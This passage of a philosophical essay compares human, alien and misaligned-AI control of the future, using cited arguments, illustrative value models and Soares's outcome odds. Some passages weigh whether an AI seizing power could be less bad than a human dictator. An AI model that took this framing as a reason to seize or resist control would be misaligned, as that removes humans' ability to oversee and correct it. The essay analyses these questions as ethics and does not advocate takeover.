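Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compared this outcome with rule by AI, starting with the average human and the average AI. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still does. Developers mostly reward AIs for being helpful and kind, and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members. He therefore expected future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person.

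However, neither an average AI nor an average person would seize power. We know roughly what humans are like, but the values of future AIs could vary much more widely. Even if the average AI is better than the average human, the AIs bad enough to seize power might be worse than the humans who would. Davidson thought this made AI takeover more worrying, but less so than it first seems, because whether a mind seizes power depends heavily on how far it respects laws and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would show that training had failed to make the AI accept human control, but the AI might still have learned decent long-term goals.

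The people most likely to seize power may be unusually callous and self-obsessed, and unlike most AIs they may want revenge or enjoy cruelty. A secure dictator might behave better, since he would have less need to mistreat anyone. But he could make disastrous mistakes that a more intelligent AI would avoid, unless he took an AI's advice. In a rough research note, Davidson leaned towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. He also warned that future AIs would get much of their training from automated tasks, which reward productivity more than kindness. Such AIs might use the universe for something with almost no value to anyone.

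Davidson argued that AIs would care about things humans could recognise. In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one critic replied that neural networks routinely learn goals their trainers never intended. Another participant pointed out that a wrong goal isn't necessarily an alien one. For example, a medical AI trained to find tumours may learn to look for the rulers that doctors place beside them, which is the wrong goal but easy to understand. The critic accepted this point, but expected the mistakes to become harder to recognise as AIs grew more complex.

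The critic also thought that a human ruler would be much less likely to cause human extinction, since most of what people want involves other people, and that things might improve as long as humans survive. Someone replied that past conquerors needed helpers, but a dictator who could replace anyone with a funnier, friendlier and more obedient AI might not keep many humans around.

There is also less reason than in the past to hope for later improvement. Dictators have always died, but MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him, and putting copies of himself throughout the government, the police and the army. Such a regime could last indefinitely and design later generations to support it.

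A dictator would also end moral trade. On the rough guess above, if 1% of people are altruists, they might control 10% of the distant galaxies in an open society. A dictator chosen at random would have a 1% chance of being an altruist, so altruists' expected share would fall to 1%. It would presumably be even lower with the kind of person who seizes power. Someone could reasonably prefer a fairly decent AI to that person, but that is no reason to prefer AI rule to rule by humanity as a whole.

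### How concern for minds could make a future worse

People whose main concern is preventing suffering don't assume that rulers who care about conscious minds are safer than an AI that doesn't. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might cause suffering in the process, but it wouldn't create minds for their own sake. Rulers who want to fill the universe with minds would create far more of them, so if those rulers were cruel or mistaken about what those minds needed, many more would suffer.

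The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) sorts the ways AI could cause suffering into controlled AI gone bad, near misses and uncontrolled AI. A near miss might be an AI that learned to fill galaxies with human-like minds but not to keep them happy. An AI further from human values might never create those minds. The institute recommends identifying the futures we least want and avoiding them, which may be much easier than getting everything right.

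Brian Tomasik expects a rogue AI to colonise the galaxy without necessarily caring whether weaker creatures suffer. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he leaves open whether this would involve more expected suffering than other futures, including human rule. Sotala and Gloor (2017) consider how superintelligence could cause suffering on an enormous scale or prevent it. The possibility of prevention favours human rule if humans would use aligned AI to protect minds everywhere and an indifferent AI would protect none.

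Whether humans or AI control the expansion might also matter less than it seems. Vinding suggests in *What might we infer about optimized futures?* that human-controlled and AI-controlled civilisations could both plausibly end in an "optimized future". If the pursuit of efficiency eventually shaped both in the same way, the amount of suffering might depend little on who had started the expansion.

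### A numerical comparison

An illustrative model can bring these disagreements together. Let *h* be the share of resources that humans would aim at what is good, and *a* the share that AIs would. Resources aimed at the good are worth 1 per unit, and everything else has a by-product value of *b* per unit. Then:

value of the human future = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *b*

value of the AI future = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

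The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | *h* | *a* | *b* | Human future | AI future | Human ÷ AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-products are nearly worthless | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.002 | about 50 |
| By-products are half as good as deliberate value | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.501 | about 1.1 |
| AIs care as much as humans do | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 1 |
| A callous dictator against a slightly better AI | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.011 | about 0.2 |

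Someone who doubts that people will converge or trade, or who expects a dictatorship, will choose a low *h*. The value of *a* depends on whether AIs come to care about the moral ideas they learn from us. Barnett and Greenblatt disagree about *b* because Greenblatt thinks deliberate effort produces far more value from the same resources.

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives:

human future − AI future = (*h* − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

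As long as *b* is below 1 and is the same for both, the better future is the one whose rulers devote more resources to the good. By-product value affects only the size of the gap. Even in the second row, where the human future is 1.1 times as good, the difference is about 5% of all the value the universe could offer, which a total utilitarian would still regard as astronomical.

The order can reverse if *b* differs between the two futures. Suppose humans aim 10% of their resources at the good but use 2% of the rest in ways that cause misery, as factory farms do. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count for 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. If each unit of misery is worth −10 and the remaining by-products are worth nothing, *b* is −0.2 for humans:

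human future = 0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.08

The AI future in the first row is worth 0.002, so it is now better than the human one, although its rulers care a hundred times less about doing good. If the AIs' workers suffered instead, with *b* at −0.2 for the AIs and 0.001 for humans, the AI future would be worth about −0.2 and the human future still 0.1. For anyone who gives suffering this much extra weight, how the working minds are treated could matter more than how much either set of rulers spends on doing good.

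## How other civilisations change the comparison

All these comparisons assume that nobody else would have used the galaxies. If alien civilisations exist, or would evolve later, an expansion from Earth may take stars they would have used, and any good they would have done there would be lost. This loss counts against the expansion whether humans or AIs direct it.

### What displacement does to the charge of bias

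Suppose human-directed expansion would create a future worth 100, AI-directed expansion would create one worth 5, and either would displace alien civilisations worth 20. The table shows the value of each future minus this loss, along with the cases where there are no aliens or where the aliens would have done better than humans. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Outcome | Nothing displaced | 20 displaced | 120 displaced |
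|---|---|---|---|
| Human-directed expansion | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| AI-directed expansion | 5 | −15 | −115 |
| Extinction with no AI successors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Human expansion is worth 95 more than AI expansion in every column, because the same loss is subtracted from both. Aliens therefore don't affect which expansion is better, provided that humans and AIs would displace them equally. But the loss does matter when comparing either expansion with extinction or with staying on Earth, which is worth little more than zero on the scale of galaxies, because it is subtracted only from expansion. With 20 displaced, AI expansion is worse than extinction, while human expansion is still better than both. With 120 displaced, both expansions are worse than extinction.

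Barnett's comparison between the asteroid and the takeover can then come out the other way. In a universe without aliens, the asteroid costs 100 and the takeover costs 95. With 20 displaced:

loss from the asteroid = 80 − 0 = 80

loss from the takeover = 80 − (−15) = 95

One reader of Christiano's argument about good successors drew the same conclusion. If there could be morally valuable aliens within reach, he wrote, an expansionist AI with no moral value would be much worse than humanity destroying itself in a nuclear war. But if the AI future were worth 90, as someone with Barnett's outlook might guess, the takeover would reduce the future's value by only 10, while the asteroid would still reduce it by 80. So the presence of aliens makes it more important to estimate what an AI future would be worth.

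The displaced value is itself uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that someone else would have used the space, that two thirds of such civilisations would do something worthwhile with it, and that their futures would be worth 60:

½ × ⅔ × 60 = 20

On these figures, an AI future worth 5 is worse than extinction whenever the chance of having neighbours is above one in eight.

A total utilitarian must count the loss even though most of these aliens don't exist yet. The 10³⁸ human lives per century that Bostrom counted don't exist yet either, and anyone who mourns human lives that never begin should also mourn alien ones. Under a strict person-affecting view, neither loss matters, and only harm to aliens who were already alive would be objectionable.

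### Whether anyone else would have used the space

Robin Hanson and colleagues (2021) have tried to estimate which other civilisations might compete for the galaxies. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* divides aliens into quiet ones and loud ones, who expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. In the paper's model, "grabby" civilisations each begin at some place and time, spread in all directions, and stop where they meet another. The model has three parameters, including how fast the civilisations expand and how often they appear, and Hanson and colleagues claim to estimate each within roughly a factor of four.

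The main evidence offered for loud aliens is that humans seem to have appeared early in the universe's history. Loud aliens would explain this because, once they have filled the universe, no new species can evolve under an empty sky. Any species that sees one, as we do, must therefore have evolved before then.

If the model is right, most galaxies will eventually be used even if no one leaves Earth, and an expansion from Earth would take a great deal of space that others would have used. Staying on Earth wouldn't keep that space free for species that have yet to evolve, because loud aliens would take it first. If life is so rare that nobody else is within reach, an expansion displaces no one and the charge of bias is unaffected.

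Soares and Bensinger's *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022) makes a similar argument. Intelligent life could perhaps have evolved on Earth 100 million years sooner. If many expansionist aliens had lived within 100 million light-years, some would probably have got here first, so the nearest are probably further away. If they are 500 million light-years away and both sides spread at nearly the speed of light, they would meet halfway, leaving humanity a region with a radius of about 250 million light-years.

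Soares and Bensinger add that if humanity destroyed itself, the stars in a region like this would go entirely to waste. This seems too strong if the aliens keep expanding, because they would cross the region within several hundred million years, and galaxies last for billions. The loss from extinction would then be the difference in value between what humans would have done with the stars and what the aliens did with them, plus whatever burned away before the aliens arrived.

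Competition with other civilisations is also a poor reason to hurry. If humanity waited 500 years before setting out, its border with them would move by 250 light-years out of 250 million, or one part in a million.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that expanding civilisations would be easy to see. It treats the grabby model as limiting how many civilisations capable of expansion exist in a given volume, not how visible their expansion is. It still concludes that civilisations that conspicuously use the energy of a whole galaxy are rare or absent. If expansion can be quiet, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that the stars are unclaimed. Newcomers might then displace aliens who exist now, not just species that would have arrived later. But a civilisation that leaves a galaxy looking untouched may be using little of it, so there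 might be room for both.

### Applying the test to humans

In Soares's parable about complexity, an AI tears apart the stars of young alien civilisations. Anyone who condemns AI expansion for harming such civilisations also has to ask what humans would do when they reached the same stars, because it would be inconsistent to count the aliens only when an AI displaces them. A defender of human expansion could avoid this by showing that humans would leave room for the aliens, trade with them, or create more value than they displaced.

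Leaving room for aliens helps most when only some of the space is contested. Suppose aliens would use half the galaxies and make that half worth 60, while humans would make each half worth 50. If humans took everything, the net value compared with extinction would be 100 − 60, or 40. If they left the contested half alone, the net value would be 50. An AI that made each half worth 2.5 would have a net value of −55 if it took everything, but 2.5 if it left the contested half alone, which is slightly better than extinction. So an AI with nearly worthless goals could still be harmless to aliens if it left them the galaxies they would use.

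Soares doubts that our distant descendants would be cruel even to aliens too weak to fight back, because human concern for others has widened as people have gained power and knowledge. Christiano's reluctance to cheat the people of Alpha Centauri is an example. But factory farming suggests that this concern can also shrink when the victims are useful and can't object. The aliens who most need room may also not have evolved yet, and so couldn't ask for it. Even a generous humanity might find it hard to leave a galaxy empty for a billion years in case intelligent life evolved there.

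Soares's generosity has limits. If humans controlled three times as many stars as a neighbouring species, he doubts they should hand over a third of their stars to make the shares equal, since he expects humans would usually do more good with them. One reader objected that this seemed unfair, because the size of each share would depend almost entirely on who evolved first.

Trade with other civilisations is a weaker reason to prefer human expansion than it first appears. Soares expects little serious fighting between advanced civilisations, because neither side could easily destroy the other and both would get more of what they wanted by negotiating. An unaligned AI would have the same reasons to bargain with a powerful neighbour, even if it cared nothing for the neighbour's welfare.

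Humans and AIs would be more likely to differ in how they treated the weak. Soares imagines "ant-people" who would happily kill us and lay eggs in our bodies if a treaty backed by force didn't stop them. He would wish them well anyway, and he thinks such goodwill is worth having even when others don't return it. He also imagines the ant-people preparing to wipe out the Fuzzies, a harmless species on a planet inside their territory. He would have humans trade for the Fuzzies' safety, and he wouldn't reduce his own concern for them to compromise with neighbours who have none. If he is right about humans, their expansion could save some civilisations that would otherwise have died, whereas an indifferent AI would have no reason to trade for the Fuzzies' safety.

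One reader pointed out that civilisations with very different values could gain enormously from trade. Aliens who cared only about the shape of molecules might agree to run conscious, joyful minds on their computers if humans adopted the right molecular shape in return. The aliens would give up almost nothing they valued. Similarly, aliens who valued happy minds could offer an unaligned AI something it wanted in return for running them. So an AI-run region might contain more good if it had neighbours than if it were alone in the universe.

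### How Soares ranks humans, aliens and AIs

The third defence, that humans would create more value than they displaced, needs an estimate of how good an alien future would be. Soares gave one in the 2022 essay when, at Bensinger's request, he estimated how likely different rulers were to produce each of seven outcomes in the region humans could reach.

- **Strong utopia:** at least 95% of the future's potential value.
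- **Weak utopia:** less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious civilisations of ordinary human minds.
- **Pretty good:** worse than a weak utopia, but at least as good as filling the region with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
- **Conscious meh:** worse than pretty good but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience.
- **Unconscious meh:** in the same range, but with little or no consciousness.
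- **Weak dystopia:** worse than an empty region.
- **Strong dystopia:** about as bad as physics allows.

Soares gave his answers as odds, which the table converts to rounded percentages, with "~0" for anything below 0.5%. He called the odds rough, unstable and off-the-cuff, and published them only because words like "likely" would have been even less informative. The table omits strong dystopia, which he put at ~0 throughout.

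| Who rules | Strong utopia | Weak utopia | Pretty good | Conscious meh | Unconscious meh | Weak dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | 100 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
| Humans who never build it, if left alone | 14 | 68 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Humans who never build it, allowing for invasion | 3 | 15 | 21 | 15 | 42 | 3 |
| A random alien species with aligned superintelligence | 1 | 1 | 43 | 22 | 27 | 5 |
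| Misaligned AI | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 10 | 90 | ~0 |

The estimate that allows for invasion assumes a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower humans, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control. It therefore mostly reflects how the future would go under aliens or misaligned AI. Humans left alone have an 85% chance of at least a pretty good future, compared with 46% for aliens and almost none for misaligned AI. Including invasion lowers the human figure to 39%, below the figure for aliens.

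Humans with aligned superintelligence get a perfect score largely because the definition assumes that people have solved every problem in aiming the AI at what they would ideally want. One reader roughly halved the odds of a good outcome because people might use an aligned AI unwisely.

Soares's scale compares each future with an empty region, so it doesn't subtract what aliens would otherwise have done there. But his ranking follows the same order as the example with 20 displaced. He thinks humans with aligned AI would do better than aliens, and aliens better than a misaligned AI. So if aliens would otherwise take the stars, a misaligned AI's expansion would be worse than human extinction, while human expansion would still be worthwhile.

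### Why he expects more from aliens than from AIs

Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AIs because evolution shaped both aliens and humans. Aliens probably also pass on their traits through something like a genome, which can hold only limited information, and have probably lived in societies. He thinks creatures selected for leaving descendants are more likely to care about things we recognise than AIs that developers train to be as intelligent as possible as quickly as possible.

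Barnett's point about training data counts against this ranking, since aliens would never have read human writing. Someone who thinks AIs easily learn values from text might rank them above aliens, while someone who thinks values come from social evolution might agree with Soares. Both are extrapolating from humans, because nobody has met an alien species or a superintelligent AI.

Soares isn't confident that aliens would feel anything. He put the probability that many advanced alien species are sentient at 25% to 33%, and added that there was about a one-in-four chance that his thinking about consciousness contained huge mistakes. As an example of something powerful without experience, he imagined a time machine that takes random actions and keeps restarting the universe until the universe is full of paperclips. It would achieve its goal without thinking or feeling anything. A reader replied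 that the machine would more probably break by accident, which would also stop the restarts. That is a fair objection to the example, but not to the idea that something could plan without feeling.

He was even more doubtful about AIs, and was about 90% sure that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious. This is why he gives misaligned AI a 90% chance of an unconscious future and almost no chance of a dystopia. He gives aliens a 5% chance of a future worse than nothing, because conscious creatures that care about experience are more likely to create both the best experiences and the worst. Someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering could accept every number in the table and still rather have a misaligned AI in charge than aliens.

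One reader thought Soares was far too sure that an AI future would contain no suffering. Before taking other people's views into account, the reader would have split the probability about evenly between an unconscious future and a weak dystopia, partly because developers train AIs on tasks such as predicting humans. The reply was that many more of the arrangements of matter related to predicting humans are unconscious than conscious. This is true of arrangements picked at random, but it is less reassuring if predicting people well tends to produce human-like minds.

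### Whether it is parochial to rank aliens below humans

Another reader found it strange to expect human values to be more cosmopolitan than alien ones. Since Soares accepts that cosmopolitan values are our own, ranking humans above aliens is partly circular. Aliens who do what they would endorse on reflection will usually fall short of what humans would endorse on reflection. Open-minded aliens could use their own standard to rank themselves first and us second, and neither species could use its ranking to persuade the other to give up its stars.

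However, Soares ranks aliens from another galaxy above misaligned AIs that humans built, so he isn't simply favouring whoever is closest to home. He also suspects that it would be good for humans to meet aliens, even though humans would then control less of the universe. Williams would have seen little need for any of these estimates, since his resisters needed no argument to side with humanity against invading aliens.

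A reader asked why humans should welcome such neighbours when they could have the whole universe, simulate evolution to produce their own aliens, choose the ones they liked best and decide how much space to give them. This might be the better plan if aliens mattered only as interesting company for us. But a country that drove out its neighbours and replaced them with more agreeable people would not have compensated the neighbours. Creating new aliens likewise doesn't seem to compensate the ones displaced, at least if they would have had lives that mattered to them.

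Soares's confidence is harder to defend than his method. He gives humans left alone an 82% chance of at least a weak utopia and gives aliens 2%, although he admits that it is hard to be confident about aliens when humans are our only example. Suppose we took the more neutral view that an average alien civilisation would be worth as much as a human one, with both at 100. In space that aliens would otherwise use, human expansion would have a net value of zero, and expansion by an AI worth 5 would have a net value of −95. Human expansion would then have positive net value only in space that nobody else would use. But anyone who gives unknown aliens this much benefit of the doubt needs a reason to give AIs so much less. If AIs were also worth 100, neither human nor AI expansion would displace more value than it created.
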